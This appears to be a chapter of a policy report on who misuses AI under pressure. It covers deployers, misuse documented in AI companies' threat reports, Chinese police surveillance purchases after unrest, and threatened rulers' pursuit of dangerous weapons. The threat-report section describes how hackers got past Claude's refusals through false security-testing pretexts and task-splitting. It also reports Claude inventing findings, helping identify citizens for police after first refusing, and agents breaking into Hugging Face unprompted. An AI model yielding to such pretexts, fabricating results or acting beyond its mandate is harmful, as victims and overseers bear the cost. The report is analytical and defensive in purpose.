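Pressure at these organisations may therefore weaken the checks well before it produces visible errors. A manager who watches only output and reversals would think the work was going well, and would not learn how much protection the company had lost until a serious fault got through.

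### Signs of an exposed deployer

Outsiders can look for most of the weaknesses described above before anything goes wrong.

| What to examine | Sign of exposure |
|---|---|
| Targets | Leaders count the savings before anyone has evaluated a trial |
| Permissions | The system can change records, spend money or use force when its task only requires it to read or advise |
| Review | Output grows faster than the number of reviewers, and more approvals come without comment |
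| Stopping | Staff have not recently run the service without the system |
| Supplier | The organisation has no tested replacement for the model |
| Appeals | People must prove the system wrong without seeing how it reached its decision |
| Warnings | Legal or safety advice stays in draft or never reaches the people who decide |

Some of the information needed to judge which organisations are most exposed is already public, and governments can require more. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make the rules behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a body the power to audit such decisions. It also proposed that the social services department finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why it had not. He et al. suggest that companies set targets for how much code people review,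 and how thoroughly, alongside their targets for output.

By these tests, the most exposed deployers are public agencies with power over people who cannot go elsewhere, especially when a savings target depends on the system. A benefits agency loses no income when it wrongly accuses a claimant, and may even record the debt as a saving, so it has less reason to investigate errors than a software company that may lose customers over faulty code. Armed forces in a long war could be even more exposed because they have less time and more secrecy, but the evidence about them is much weaker.

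A savings target is probably the earliest warning sign. Robodebt's target appeared in the May 2015 budget, about 19 months before newspapers reported on its incorrect debts.

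## Who has deliberately misused AI systems built by others?

Most of what the public knows about outside attackers' use of AI comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe accounts they have banned and what the users were trying to do. The reports cover government hackers, propagandists, fraudsters and rival AI developers. Only some of these groups were visibly under pressure.

### Who the companies have caught

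Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that used its model Claude and that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The table lists six of them, with Anthropic's own attributions.

| Who | What they did with Claude's help | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to Russian espionage | Stole email and drone technology | More than 20 organisations targeted |
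| Chinese-speaking hackers, two of them students | Spied on companies and governments | About 50 organisations targeted |
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Stole data and demanded payment | Data from about 200 organisations taken through one supplier |
| A French-speaking activist | Broke into political and media organisations and exposed personal data | At least 14 of 42 targets entered |
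| A French advertising agency | Ran fake news websites | 8,913 articles on about 70 sites |
| A Chinese app studio | Ran dating apps with AI posing as people | Conversations with at least 25,000 people in two weeks |

Criminals were using Claude in similar ways a year earlier. One extorted 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and sometimes demanded ransoms of more than $500,000, according to *‘Vibe-hacking’ rises as a top AI threat, Anthropic exposes Claude abuse cases* (2025).

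Propagandists have had less success. AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce, but most of the content Anthropic found in nine influence operations drew little or no response from real people. The advertising agency changed its politics from site to site, apparently to suit whoever was paying, but hardly anyone read the articles. The operations with the widest reach already had a broadcaster, such as a radio station in the Central African Republic that carried Russian talking points.

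OpenAI's reports show a similar mixture. Four of the ten cases in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) probably originated in China, and others came from Cambodia, the Philippines, Russia and Iran. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) lists three cases of fraud, one operation aimed at particular people and four covert influence campaigns.

Cases of individuals using AI to plan violence tend to become public through the police. In January 2025, for example, Las Vegas police said that a soldier who blew up a vehicle outside a hotel had used ChatGPT to ask about explosives.

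### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The best-known case is a hacking campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

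The hackers used Claude Code, a programming agent. They chose the targets and approved the most important decisions, such as when to move from reconnaissance to an attack and which stolen data to keep. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the remaining tactical work. In one typical stage, the agent worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

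Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the hackers got around this by claiming to work for security companies testing their clients' defences, and by dividing the attack into tasks that looked harmless separately. But Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

Security specialists questioned the report almost immediately. SC Media pointed out that a handful of successes among 30 targets is a rate of only about 10 to 17%, that Anthropic had not explained how it identified the group, and that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the attribution. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, others complained that the report contained no technical traces defenders could look for in their own networks. *Security researchers question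 whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that some doubted AI agents could complete such long tasks without human help, and that the researcher Kevin Beaumont said the attackers were not inventing anything new. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said the country does not support hacking.

The doubts about autonomy have weakened since then. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone telling them to. This is good evidence from another company that agents can carry out a long attack. Beaumont's point about novelty still holds, since Anthropic says GTG-1002 relied mainly on ordinary, freely available hacking tools. The attribution to the Chinese state depends on evidence that Anthropic has not published.

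### What pressure did

North Korea is the clearest case of misuse under pressure. International sanctions restrict its legal trade, and its government has long earned foreign currency by placing workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes such workers using Claude to get technical jobs at large US companies and then do the work. These workers used to need years of training, which limited how many the government could deploy. Claude enabled people who could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English to pass technical interviews.

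Sanctions help explain why North Korea wanted the money, and AI helps explain how more of its workers could earn it. But the scheme is older than modern AI models. A government with a strong need for money adopted a tool that suited its existing plan, which does not show that sanctions made it more willing to misuse AI.

A Russian case provides more direct evidence of motive. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find intermediaries in China and Hong Kong that could obtain European goods for Russian customers. He told his director in briefings that this was a way to evade European trade controls. Anthropic easily established his motive, but the misuse was hard to detect because each request looked like ordinary office work.

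War also affects what states and their supporters try to do with AI. The Russian hackers mainly targeted Ukrainian officials and companies that make drone parts. A group of Russian freelancers used Claude to write software for attack drones and trained a separate recognition system on footage of fighting in Ukraine. But governments also spy and develop weapons in peacetime. A China-based user used Claude to help draft a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes, apparently to win a naval contract. War may have made the Russian projects more urgent, but these cases don't show how many would have happened without it.

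Competitive pressure is easier to see among AI developers. Anthropic accuses seven laboratories based in China of illicit distillation, the secret collection of a model's answers on a huge scale to train another model to imitate it. It says operators affiliated with Alibaba were behind more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. It also says that Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days without telling the customers, and kept at least some of the answers for training.

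Developers that are behind have an obvious reason to copy, because it is much cheaper than discovering the same methods independently. Followers in the race models behave similarly, never slowing down until they catch up. Besides costing Anthropic revenue, copying can give a model dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. Moonshot's customers also did not know that their private information was going to another company. Anthropic is making these accusations against its competitors, though, so they need independent confirmation more than most of its other claims.

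The reports show most of the remaining groups taking an opportunity rather than responding to pressure. The dating-app studio wanted money, but nothing suggests it was close to bankruptcy. OpenAI has found that many users add AI to methods they already had. Its October 2025 report describes a scam network, apparently based in Cambodia, that tried to make its existing work more efficient and error-free.

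This is only weak evidence that pressure was absent. An AI company can read a fraudster's prompts, but it cannot see his debts or any threats against him. Threat reports are therefore likely to miss financial pressure in particular, while sanctions and wars are public.

### Willingness and ability

AI can make attackers more dangerous without making them more willing to do harm. In the formula for expected harm, this increases access but not the chance of a harmful choice. An increase in misuse could just mean that people who already wanted to attack someone have become able to.

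In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score based on who the user was, how much the model contributed and what damage resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the increase.

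Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the other parts of these scores. Most of the 832 users wanted help before an attack, and 560 used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it to move between computers inside a victim's network, but they averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The scores measure how much concern a case deserves, so they do not prove that unskilled users caused as much damage as experts.

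The French-speaking activist, working alone with stolen access to Claude, hacked into at least 14 organisations and built a search engine that let anyone look up people connected with a political movement. Anthropic found the activist in the spring of 2026, roughly six to eight months after it detected GTG-1002, the suspected state operation in which it first documented the use of AI agents to carry out attacks. In that time, the method had spread to criminals and lone individuals, partly because anyone can download software that organises agents for an attack.

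Dangerous physical work has been harder to delegate to AI. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and had plans for a missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres. The group had working hardware, people who understood weapons, and Claude's help, but the one guided rocket it test-fired seems to have failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why.

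The only randomised test of this limit comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks modelled on the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic code. About 5.2% of those who could use AI models completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant either.

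The trial is evidence that the models of 2025 could not turn an ordinary person into a competent virologist within weeks. It is weak evidence about newer models and no evidence about trained scientists, who already have the practical skills the novices lacked. Anthropic found researchers who were evading its regional restrictions to get help with potentially dangerous virus studies. In one case, Claude drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. Anthropic does not claim that these scientists intended harm, so their work does not count as misuse by the definition used here. But they are closer to a dangerous capability than the novices, and AI may save them more time.

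### How quickly weaker actors catch up

Bans do not affect an attacker who runs an open-weight model, and anyone with the technical skill can retrain such a model to remove its safeguards. A developer's bans and filters on a leading closed model can therefore protect the public only until open-weight models become as capable.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. That estimate is only a rough guide because it is old and measured general ability. The lag could be longer for the skills that made GTG-1002 dangerous, which depend on an agent working reliably for long periods. Illicit distillation could shorten the lag if the developers who copy Claude publish their models' weights.

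Attackers may not need weaker models to catch up fully with leading ones, because they can use a leading model to build a tool and a weaker one to run it. A consultant apparently working with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to write a surveillance system designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on a local model, so banning the consultant from Claude had no effect on the system already in use.

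Restrictions on the strongest closed models still seem to matter. In the operations it reported, Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of distillation. One Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never reached it. The group wanted a capability it could not yet download, which suggests that even a short lead over downloadable models offers some protection.

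### What threat reports leave out

Threat reports omit attackers who use downloaded models and those who were never caught. The second group probably includes the most careful professionals, because splitting a project among several accounts makes it harder to detect. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains that attackers also split their work among several companies' models, so one company may see only a harmless part of the operation.

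Anthropic also chose the most notable and novel cases rather than a random sample, so nobody can use them to calculate what share of misuse comes from governments or from any particular country. Its rules affect where it looks for misuse. It does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, so every user there breaks its rules just by using Claude. One search covered 30 days of activity connected with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Such a search cannot find misuse by a friendly government or a lawful customer.

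Some of the actors named in the reports come from countries other than the usual rivals of the United States. Anthropic links one influence operation to officials of the United Arab Emirates, another to a technology company in Istanbul, and a surveillance platform to an Israeli-Singaporean firm.

An AI company also has an interest in how it reports these cases. A dramatic case makes its model look powerful and its staff look vigilant, and accounts of Chinese copying support its arguments for restricting competitors. But Anthropic also reports failures that a company wanting only to look good would leave out. It admits that Claude first refused but then helped a user linked to Chinese police name ten private citizens for official "control", and that the operator of one banned platform was back within days.

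The most reliable cases are those that outsiders to the company can check. Microsoft separately described the Russian hackers' method of attacking hotel guests through the hotels' internet connections. Journalists had documented the surveillance firm's product in 2023, and a research group tracking the Russian mercenary company Wagner gave Anthropic the tip about the radio station. GTG-1002 is much better known than any of these cases, but the public evidence for who was behind it is weaker.

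## Do governments facing unrest turn to AI for control?

Threat reports reveal little about police forces that buy surveillance systems lawfully, but many of these purchases leave public records. Economists who compared those records with reports of protest found that local police in China bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest. Autocracies and weak democracies also seem to import more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, but the evidence for this is weaker.

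Buying such a system is not in itself misuse. Police can use the same cameras to find a murderer or to list everyone who attended a peaceful demonstration, and only the second is misuse. Purchases therefore show what a government has equipped itself to do, which may differ from what it does.

### Unrest and police purchases in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined records of unrest in China with records of government contracts. They took 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news articles around the world. They then searched almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for the names of 7,837 companies that work on facial recognition, and found 28,023 contracts with police forces and other public security agencies. In one of them, a city police department in Heilongjiang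 province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

The researchers then tracked China's prefectures, the level of government below the province, each quarter. They compared each prefecture with itself at other times, so the results cannot simply reflect some places always having both more protests and more police technology. They also accounted for nationwide changes and for differences in local income, population and government revenue.

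When unrest was one standard deviation higher, public security agencies' AI purchases were about 0.20 standard deviations higher in the next quarter. By the paper's summary figures, about 18 more unrest events in a quarter were followed by about 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7. That is roughly four extra contracts for every 100 extra events.

The timing suggests that police bought AI in reaction to unrest and not in preparation for it. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, rose sharply in the quarter afterwards and then fell back. If police had expected trouble, or if city growth had driven both unrest and purchases, purchases should have climbed beforehand. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. Facial recognition needs good video to work, so this makes it less likely that the AI contracts were just for show.

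### Weather as a test of cause and effect

Timing alone cannot prove that unrest caused the purchases. A factory closure might lead to protests in spring and a larger security budget in summer, even if the protests had no effect on the budget. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to identify unrest whose cause was unrelated to purchasing plans.

Suppose protests break out in several parts of China on the same day. Two similar cities both have angry residents, but a thunderstorm keeps people at home in one of them. Because the police don't control the weather, the storm determines almost at random which city has a protest. If the dry city then buys more AI, the protest is the most likely reason.

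The researchers combined 18 weather measurements, such as rain, thunder, wind speed and visibility, with each other and with whether unrest had occurred elsewhere in China that day. An algorithm selected the combinations that best predicted local unrest. The researchers then added up the predictions for each quarter and tested whether prefectures with more predicted unrest bought more AI in the next quarter.

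The estimated effect was 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, nearly twice the 0.20 found in the simple comparison. However, the method divides the data at random, and those figures come from a single division. Across 100 divisions, the median estimate was 0.24, so the true effect is probably closer to 0.20 than to the larger figures.

The method works only if weather affects police purchases through unrest alone. A flood could break this assumption by damaging the local economy and changing what the government can afford, but controlling for local income and revenue made almost no difference to the results. Weather also did not predict AI purchases when unrest elsewhere was left out of the analysis, as we would expect if weather mattered only by stopping or encouraging protests.

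### The effect on later protests and police hiring

Testing whether the technology suppresses unrest is harder. Police buy the most AI where they have had unrest, so a simple comparison could make AI appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues instead tested whether weather that usually encourages unrest had a smaller effect in prefectures that already had more police AI.

A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. This estimate is imprecise, and in two of the four versions it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The result is clearer for prefectures that had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, where the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone made no clear difference.

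AI bought by schools, hospitals and other bodies outside public security had no clear effect on unrest. This counts against the explanation that well-run local governments both buy modern technology and have fewer protests. However, the study cannot fully separate the effect of AI from that of other kinds of repression, because a police force that buys facial recognition may also recruit more informers or arrest more organisers.

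Censorship may also distort the result, because GDELT counts only events that journalists report. If better surveillance helps officials keep protests out of the news, the apparent fall in unrest is partly a fall in reporting. But the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, even though censors probably treat the three differently. The GDELT counts also closely matched those from Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government. Censorship is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

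A year after buying AI, police departments hired significantly fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits went into desk jobs instead of patrols. This could weaken an important check on a government, because patrol officers sometimes refuse to act against a crowd that includes their neighbours, and a ruler who needs fewer officers depends less on their loyalty. The study did not test this, but its results on protest also suggest that AI weakens checks on government, since public protest is one of the few checks on an autocratic government.

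### From local unrest to exports

The contracts also led the companies that won them to produce more software. Beraja and colleagues studied firms whose first contract from a public security agency came from a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years, these firms had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About five of the extra products were for commercial customers. Before the firms won the contracts, their software output had not been growing faster than that of other firms.

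The paper calls these contracts politically motivated, but it infers the motive from their timing, and police would have signed some of them anyway. Comparable contracts with agencies outside public security led to a smaller increase. One likely reason is that police give their suppliers large amounts of video and other data, which the companies can use to train products for other customers. Adjusting for firm and contract size reduced the difference between the two kinds of contract from about ten products to four.

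Winning a public security contract after unrest also made a firm 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than winning another kind of government contract. Protests in one Chinese city may therefore give governments elsewhere more access to better surveillance products. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI, or its AI industry mainly to repression.

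### Which governments import it

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a study by Beraja, Kao and colleagues revised in 2025, covers 1,636 AI trade deals made between 2008 and 2021, involving 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. The researchers started with sources gathered by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, then searched company websites and news reports. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

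The main analysis divides the 100 largest economies into mature democracies and a second group of autocracies and weak democracies. In the second group, a country was about 7 percentage points more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in a year when its unrest was one standard deviation higher. The estimate rises to between 9 and 10 points after adjusting for each country's own trend, and changes little after also adjusting for its trade and income. The first estimate narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5% level, and the others barely reach it.

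Imports did not rise in the years before or after the unrest. Mature democracies showed no similar pattern. In years of unrest, autocracies and weak democracies did not buy more of China's other advanced technologies or more surveillance AI from the United States. They did buy more Chinese weapons, which suggests that some were strengthening their security forces in several ways at once.

This is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the Chinese study provides. The data are annual, so they cannot show whether a deal came before or after protests in the same year, and there is no equivalent of the weather test. The definition of unrest is also much broader and includes investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence. A country could have a high score because of a bitter political scandal, without any street protests.

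The number of deals gives a very different impression from their timing:

| Average number of surveillance AI deals per importing country, 2008–2021 | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies imported more than twice as much, partly because they tend to be richer. The finding about unrest is therefore about when governments buy and from whom, and does not show that autocracies buy more. China supplied about a quarter of the second group's deals, compared with 9% of those in mature democracies.

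The lack of a pattern among mature democracies does not show that they avoid using AI against protesters. The study records only imports, so it misses police departments that buy from companies in their own country, as many American departments do. A government that already has plenty of surveillance technology may also have no need to buy more in a crisis.

Company announcements are also an imperfect record. Firms do publicise sales that critics might object to, including deals with Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, but a government in a crisis may insist on secrecy, in which case the study would understate the link with unrest. American companies might be especially reluctant to announce sales to autocracies, although the comparisons between China and other exporters barely changed when the researchers left out the United States. The researchers know the value of only about 5% of the deals, so most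 of the analysis treats a small pilot and a nationwide system alike.

Beraja and colleagues also found that elections became less free and fair in the autocracies and weak democracies that imported the most Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. They do not claim that the technology caused this. A ruler determined to keep power may buy cameras and harass the opposition for the same reason. The estimated decline was about as large for imports from the United States, though less certain, so the political purpose may matter more than the supplier. This is a problem for export controls that only one country enforces.

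Of the 21 non-democracies and weak democracies that imported more than the median amount of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. With so few cases, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five.

### Language models and policing since 2025

Both studies mainly describe the facial recognition of the 2010s. Language models can also search messages for criticism of the government, summarise what someone has written over several years and draft police reports. Chinese police were hiring people for this kind of desk work after they bought facial recognition. A government that could film a crowd but lacked the staff to investigate everyone in it may soon be able to investigate far more of them.

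Some governments, or people working for them, have already tried to use AI for control. Anthropic's examples include the user linked to Chinese police and the consultant who built Mali's phone surveillance system, but neither case shows whether unrest was the motive.

Governments can also use AI to discredit critics abroad. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Is Powering Transnational Repression* describes a reported Chinese government campaign in 2025 against Rushan Abbas, who founded the Campaign for Uyghurs in the United States. People linked to the Chinese state circulated a deepfake, a fake video made with AI, apparently to damage her reputation. More governments could afford a campaign like this because it doesn't require a camera network.

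Police still rely on older technology, which they now combine with newer systems. Chinese authorities have installed facial-recognition cameras in residential buildings, hotels and karaoke bars, according to Lawfare. A police department in Fujian province said the aim was "controlling and managing people". Police robots in public places use facial recognition to look for wanted people, mostly without human input. If an autonomous system misidentifies someone, there may be no officer present to notice.

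Police in democracies are also adopting AI quickly. Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026) reports that AI increasingly influences whom American police stop, where they patrol, how they write reports and how they analyse evidence. Its use is spreading faster than public rules to govern it. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* describes a study of six AI systems used for surveillance, predictive policing or manipulating information. The researchers deliberately chose systems from both democracies and autocracies, including number-plate cameras made by the American company Flock Safety and facial-recognition vans used by 13 UK police forces.

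In the United States, the main pressure seems to be understaffing. About 75% of officers in a survey cited by Axios said understaffing had delayed backup in emergencies. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports that Rick Smith, chief executive of the police technology company Axon, told investors understaffed departments were moving money from hiring to technology. He has an interest in saying so, but the Chinese data show a similar shift from officers to AI.

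The original reason for buying a system does not limit its later use. Suppose a city installs number-plate cameras because it cannot recruit enough officers. Five years later, a mayor facing protests wants to know who drove to a demonstration. The mayor can use the existing cameras without a new contract, so a study of purchases would show no response to the unrest. Courts, journalists and rules on data access may still stop the mayor, and these checks matter more than why the city bought the cameras.

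### Control and catastrophe

Legitimacy pressure is a better predictor of governments acquiring AI for control than of their misusing it catastrophically. The Chinese study gives fairly strong evidence that unrest leads to AI purchases, and moderate evidence that these purchases help suppress later unrest. Neither study measures mass killing, attacks on other countries or AI systems acting outside their operators' authority. They also don't examine whether police under pressure skip testing their AI systems, so they cannot show whether unrest makes loss of control more likely.

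A ruler who faces protests usually wants to go on governing the same country, and so has reason to prefer surveillance to highly destructive weapons. Surveillance lets the police pick out organisers without disrupting everyone else's work. A weapon that killed large numbers of people or wrecked the economy would destroy much of what the ruler was trying to keep. This reasoning is less reliable when a ruler expects to lose everything, and some governments have used chemical weapons against their own populations.

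Repression can still cause a great deal of harm without a catastrophe. In a hypothetical example, a government already has a surveillance system, so its access is 1.0. Unrest gives it a 50% chance each year of using the system against peaceful critics, and its weak courts and press fail to prevent the harm 90% of the time. Even with a severity of only 1, compared with 100 for the leading laboratory in the earlier example, the government's expected harm is 0.45 a year, slightly more than the laboratory's 0.40.

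## Do threatened rulers take greater risks with dangerous weapons?

A ruler who expects to lose power may take a risk that could ruin his country. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. The history of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons supports the idea only in part. Rulers whom nobody at home can restrain have pursued nuclear weapons more often than others, but leaders do not reliably become more reckless as the threat to their position grows.

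### Gambling for resurrection

Suppose a president is losing a civil war and has a 10% chance of keeping power if he does nothing. Using a dangerous new weapon would raise that chance to 30%, but it would also have a 70% chance of causing a national disaster that removes him. The country would be far better off if he did nothing, but he has a better chance of keeping power if he uses the weapon. Losing office is the same loss to him whether or not the country is also ruined, so he does not bear the full harm of the disaster.

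Whether a threatened ruler gambles on a dangerous weapon depends on how secure he is and what happens to him if he loses power. Suppose the weapon gives him a 30% chance of keeping power and a 70% chance of losing it in a disaster, while without the weapon he has a 10% chance of keeping power. If that last chance were 40%, he would not gamble. If keeping power is worth 1 to him, losing it quietly 0, and losing it in a disaster −d, the gamble is worth 0.3 − 0.7d, which is better than 0.1 only if d is below about 0.29. A president who could retire safely abroad might therefore decide to wait. One who expects his enemies to kill him however he loses power will gamble, because the weapon makes losing less likely.

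*Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) treats the problem as one of hidden information. A head of state usually knows more than the public about a foreign intervention, so citizens find it hard to tell whether he is acting in their interest. *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) explains that, in this model, the way voters try to discipline a leader they cannot fully observe gives some leaders a reason to take risks.

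Goemans and Fey show that the same incentive can arise when nobody is hiding anything. In their model, a leader stays in office if more than half of his supporters back him. The outcome of the crisis, x, ranges from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and each supporter backs him with probability x. With n supporters, his chance of staying in office is approximately Φ[√n(x − ½)], where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises in an S-shaped curve.

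The table applies this formula to a leader with 100 supporters. He can accept the present outcome or take a gamble that is equally likely to raise or lower it by 0.1.

| Present outcome | Chance of staying in office if he accepts it | Chance if he gambles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (losing) | 16% | 26% |
| 0.6 (winning) | 84% | 74% |

The gamble leaves the country's average outcome unchanged, but it helps a leader who is losing and hurts one who is winning. Supporters could remove the incentive by promising to keep a leader who accepts a modest defeat, but he could not trust them to keep that promise once he had lost.

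Goemans and Fey's main example is Germany in the First World War. By the end of 1916, its leaders were desperate for a peace that would satisfy their supporters at home. They launched unrestricted submarine warfare although they knew it would probably bring the United States into the war. Britain understood the danger from the submarines but would not offer terms that might have made the gamble unnecessary.

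### Insecure leaders often avoid conflict

*Peace through Insecurity* (Chiozza and Goemans, 2003) examined all leaders between 1919 and 1992 and found that those at higher risk of losing office were less likely to start an international crisis. If gambling for resurrection were common, they should have been more likely to start one. Because a crisis can also put a leader's job at risk, the paper estimated the effects in both directions together. Starting a crisis seemed to make leaders more likely to lose office, which may be why insecure leaders held back.

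In *War and the Reelection Motive*, Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder (2013) studied 48 democracies with term limits and found that leaders in their final term were more likely to start conflicts than leaders who could run again. Final-term leaders cannot win another term through a successful war, so gambling for resurrection does not explain this. A more likely reason is that voters can no longer punish them.

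These findings count against a general rule that threatened leaders become reckless. They are weaker evidence about the rare leader who is almost certain to fall, because they average over thousands of ordinary years in office. In Goemans and Fey's model, too, only leaders facing a bad outcome want to gamble. Rulers can also take risks other than starting a war. A ruler may avoid a war that would make his generals powerful but still want a weapon that makes him less dependent on them.

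### Weapons for use at home

The political scientist Gregory Koblentz argues that authoritarian governments acquire and use chemical and biological weapons to protect themselves from coups, insurgencies and domestic rivals, as well as foreign enemies. Most accounts of why states acquire these weapons concentrate on foreign enemies. According to the summary of his argument reproduced in Pandora Report's *Koblentz on Viral Warfare, Cyber Security, Chem/Bio, and Nuclear Weapons Accidents*, he uses Iraq and South Africa to show how internal threats affect decisions about these weapons, and Syria to show how a government without political legitimacy may use them against its own people.

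In Iraq, the internal and external threats were hard to separate. Saddam Hussein needed a larger army for his war with Iran in the 1980s, but feared that a larger army might overthrow him. Chemical weapons gave him more firepower without more soldiers. His forces also used them against Iraqi Kurds, most notoriously in the town of Halabja in 1988.

South Africa's apartheid government denied most of its population the vote, so it had internal enemies even when no neighbour could defeat it. In the 1980s it ran a secret chemical and biological programme. An observer who looked only at neighbouring armies would have underestimated its reasons for running the programme.

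Syria is the clearest case of a ruler using chemical weapons to survive. CSIS's *Emerging Trends in Chemical Weapons Usage in the Middle East* reports that nobody had used them in the region for 25 years until Bashar al-Assad's government did. American threats to respond failed to stop him. According to an analysis published by Middlebury, the Americans were enforcing a norm, while Assad was fighting for his survival and would go ahead whatever they did.

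A threat also works badly without an assurance that the ruler will be safe if he obeys. According to the same analysis, Saddam never told the United States that he no longer had such weapons because he expected an invasion anyway. Libya's Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003, and rebels with NATO air support overthrew and killed him in 2011. The Wilson Center warns that authoritarian leaders may now have a personal interest in keeping their nuclear ambitions, because they associate disarmament with losing their power and their lives.

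Giving up a weapon can protect a ruler if foreign governments need him to carry out the agreement. After Syria agreed to destroy its chemical weapons in 2013, some policymakers complained that the deal had given Assad insurance against foreign-backed regime change, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The disarmament proved incomplete, and some of the weapons were still unaccounted for more than a year after his overthrow, according to the Center's *Assad loyalists are regrouping* (2026).

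Three striking cases cannot show how often regime insecurity leads governments to seek or use such weapons. Many governments have faced coups and insurgencies without doing either, and a study that selects only governments that sought or used these weapons will leave them out.

### Rulers who fear their own armies

Coup-proofing means organising an army so that it cannot overthrow the ruler. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) describes how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria did this. They relied on groups with special loyalty to the regime, built parallel armed forces and set up several internal security agencies. Each force could then watch the others.

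These measures make an army worse at fighting. Saddam restricted communication between senior officers so tightly that units could barely plan or train together. In Syria, Bashar al-Assad's father Hafez was unwilling to promote officers from outside his Alawite minority. If a foreign enemy then threatens such a ruler, he can restore good officers to command, but they might turn on him. He can also look for an ally to defend him, or seek a weapon that needs few soldiers, since scientists working on a bomb are much less likely to stage a coup than generals are.

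Worldwide data from 1970 to 2001 fit this account. Leaders who had coup-proofed their armies and faced external threats tended to compensate by pursuing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and by forming alliances. But the data on secret programmes are uncertain. Some lists include Peru, for example, although its military denied using chemical weapons and experts could not confirm that it had a programme.

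Coup-proofing also helps to explain why insecure leaders might seek unconventional weapons even though there is evidence that they avoid international crises. A ruler who has weakened his army to prevent a coup has good reason to avoid a war, but the same weakness makes an unconventional weapon more attractive.

### Personalist regimes and nuclear weapons

Until about 2011, most statistical studies found that democracies and dictatorships were about equally likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks (2014), in *Making It Personal*, argue that these studies missed a large difference among dictatorships by treating them all alike. In a military junta or a one-party state with strong institutions, other senior figures can remove a leader whose plans endanger them. They usually cannot do so in a personalist regime, where one leader has broken the independence of the party and the army.

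A threatened ruler has more to gain from a nuclear weapon, because it may deter foreign powers from overthrowing him and does not require a strong army. He also has less to fear from international penalties. If sanctions impoverish the country, he can still live well and blame foreigners. Weeks told On Wisconsin, a university magazine, that less constrained leaders do not feel the penalties for a nuclear programme in the same way as other leaders do.

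The detailed results here come from an earlier draft, *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2012), so the published figures may differ slightly. The data cover 1946 to 2009 and record, for each country and year, whether the government was pursuing nuclear weapons. Experts disagree about when some programmes began and ended, so Way and Weeks ran every analysis with two independent sets of dates. They dropped a country from the data once it had nuclear weapons.

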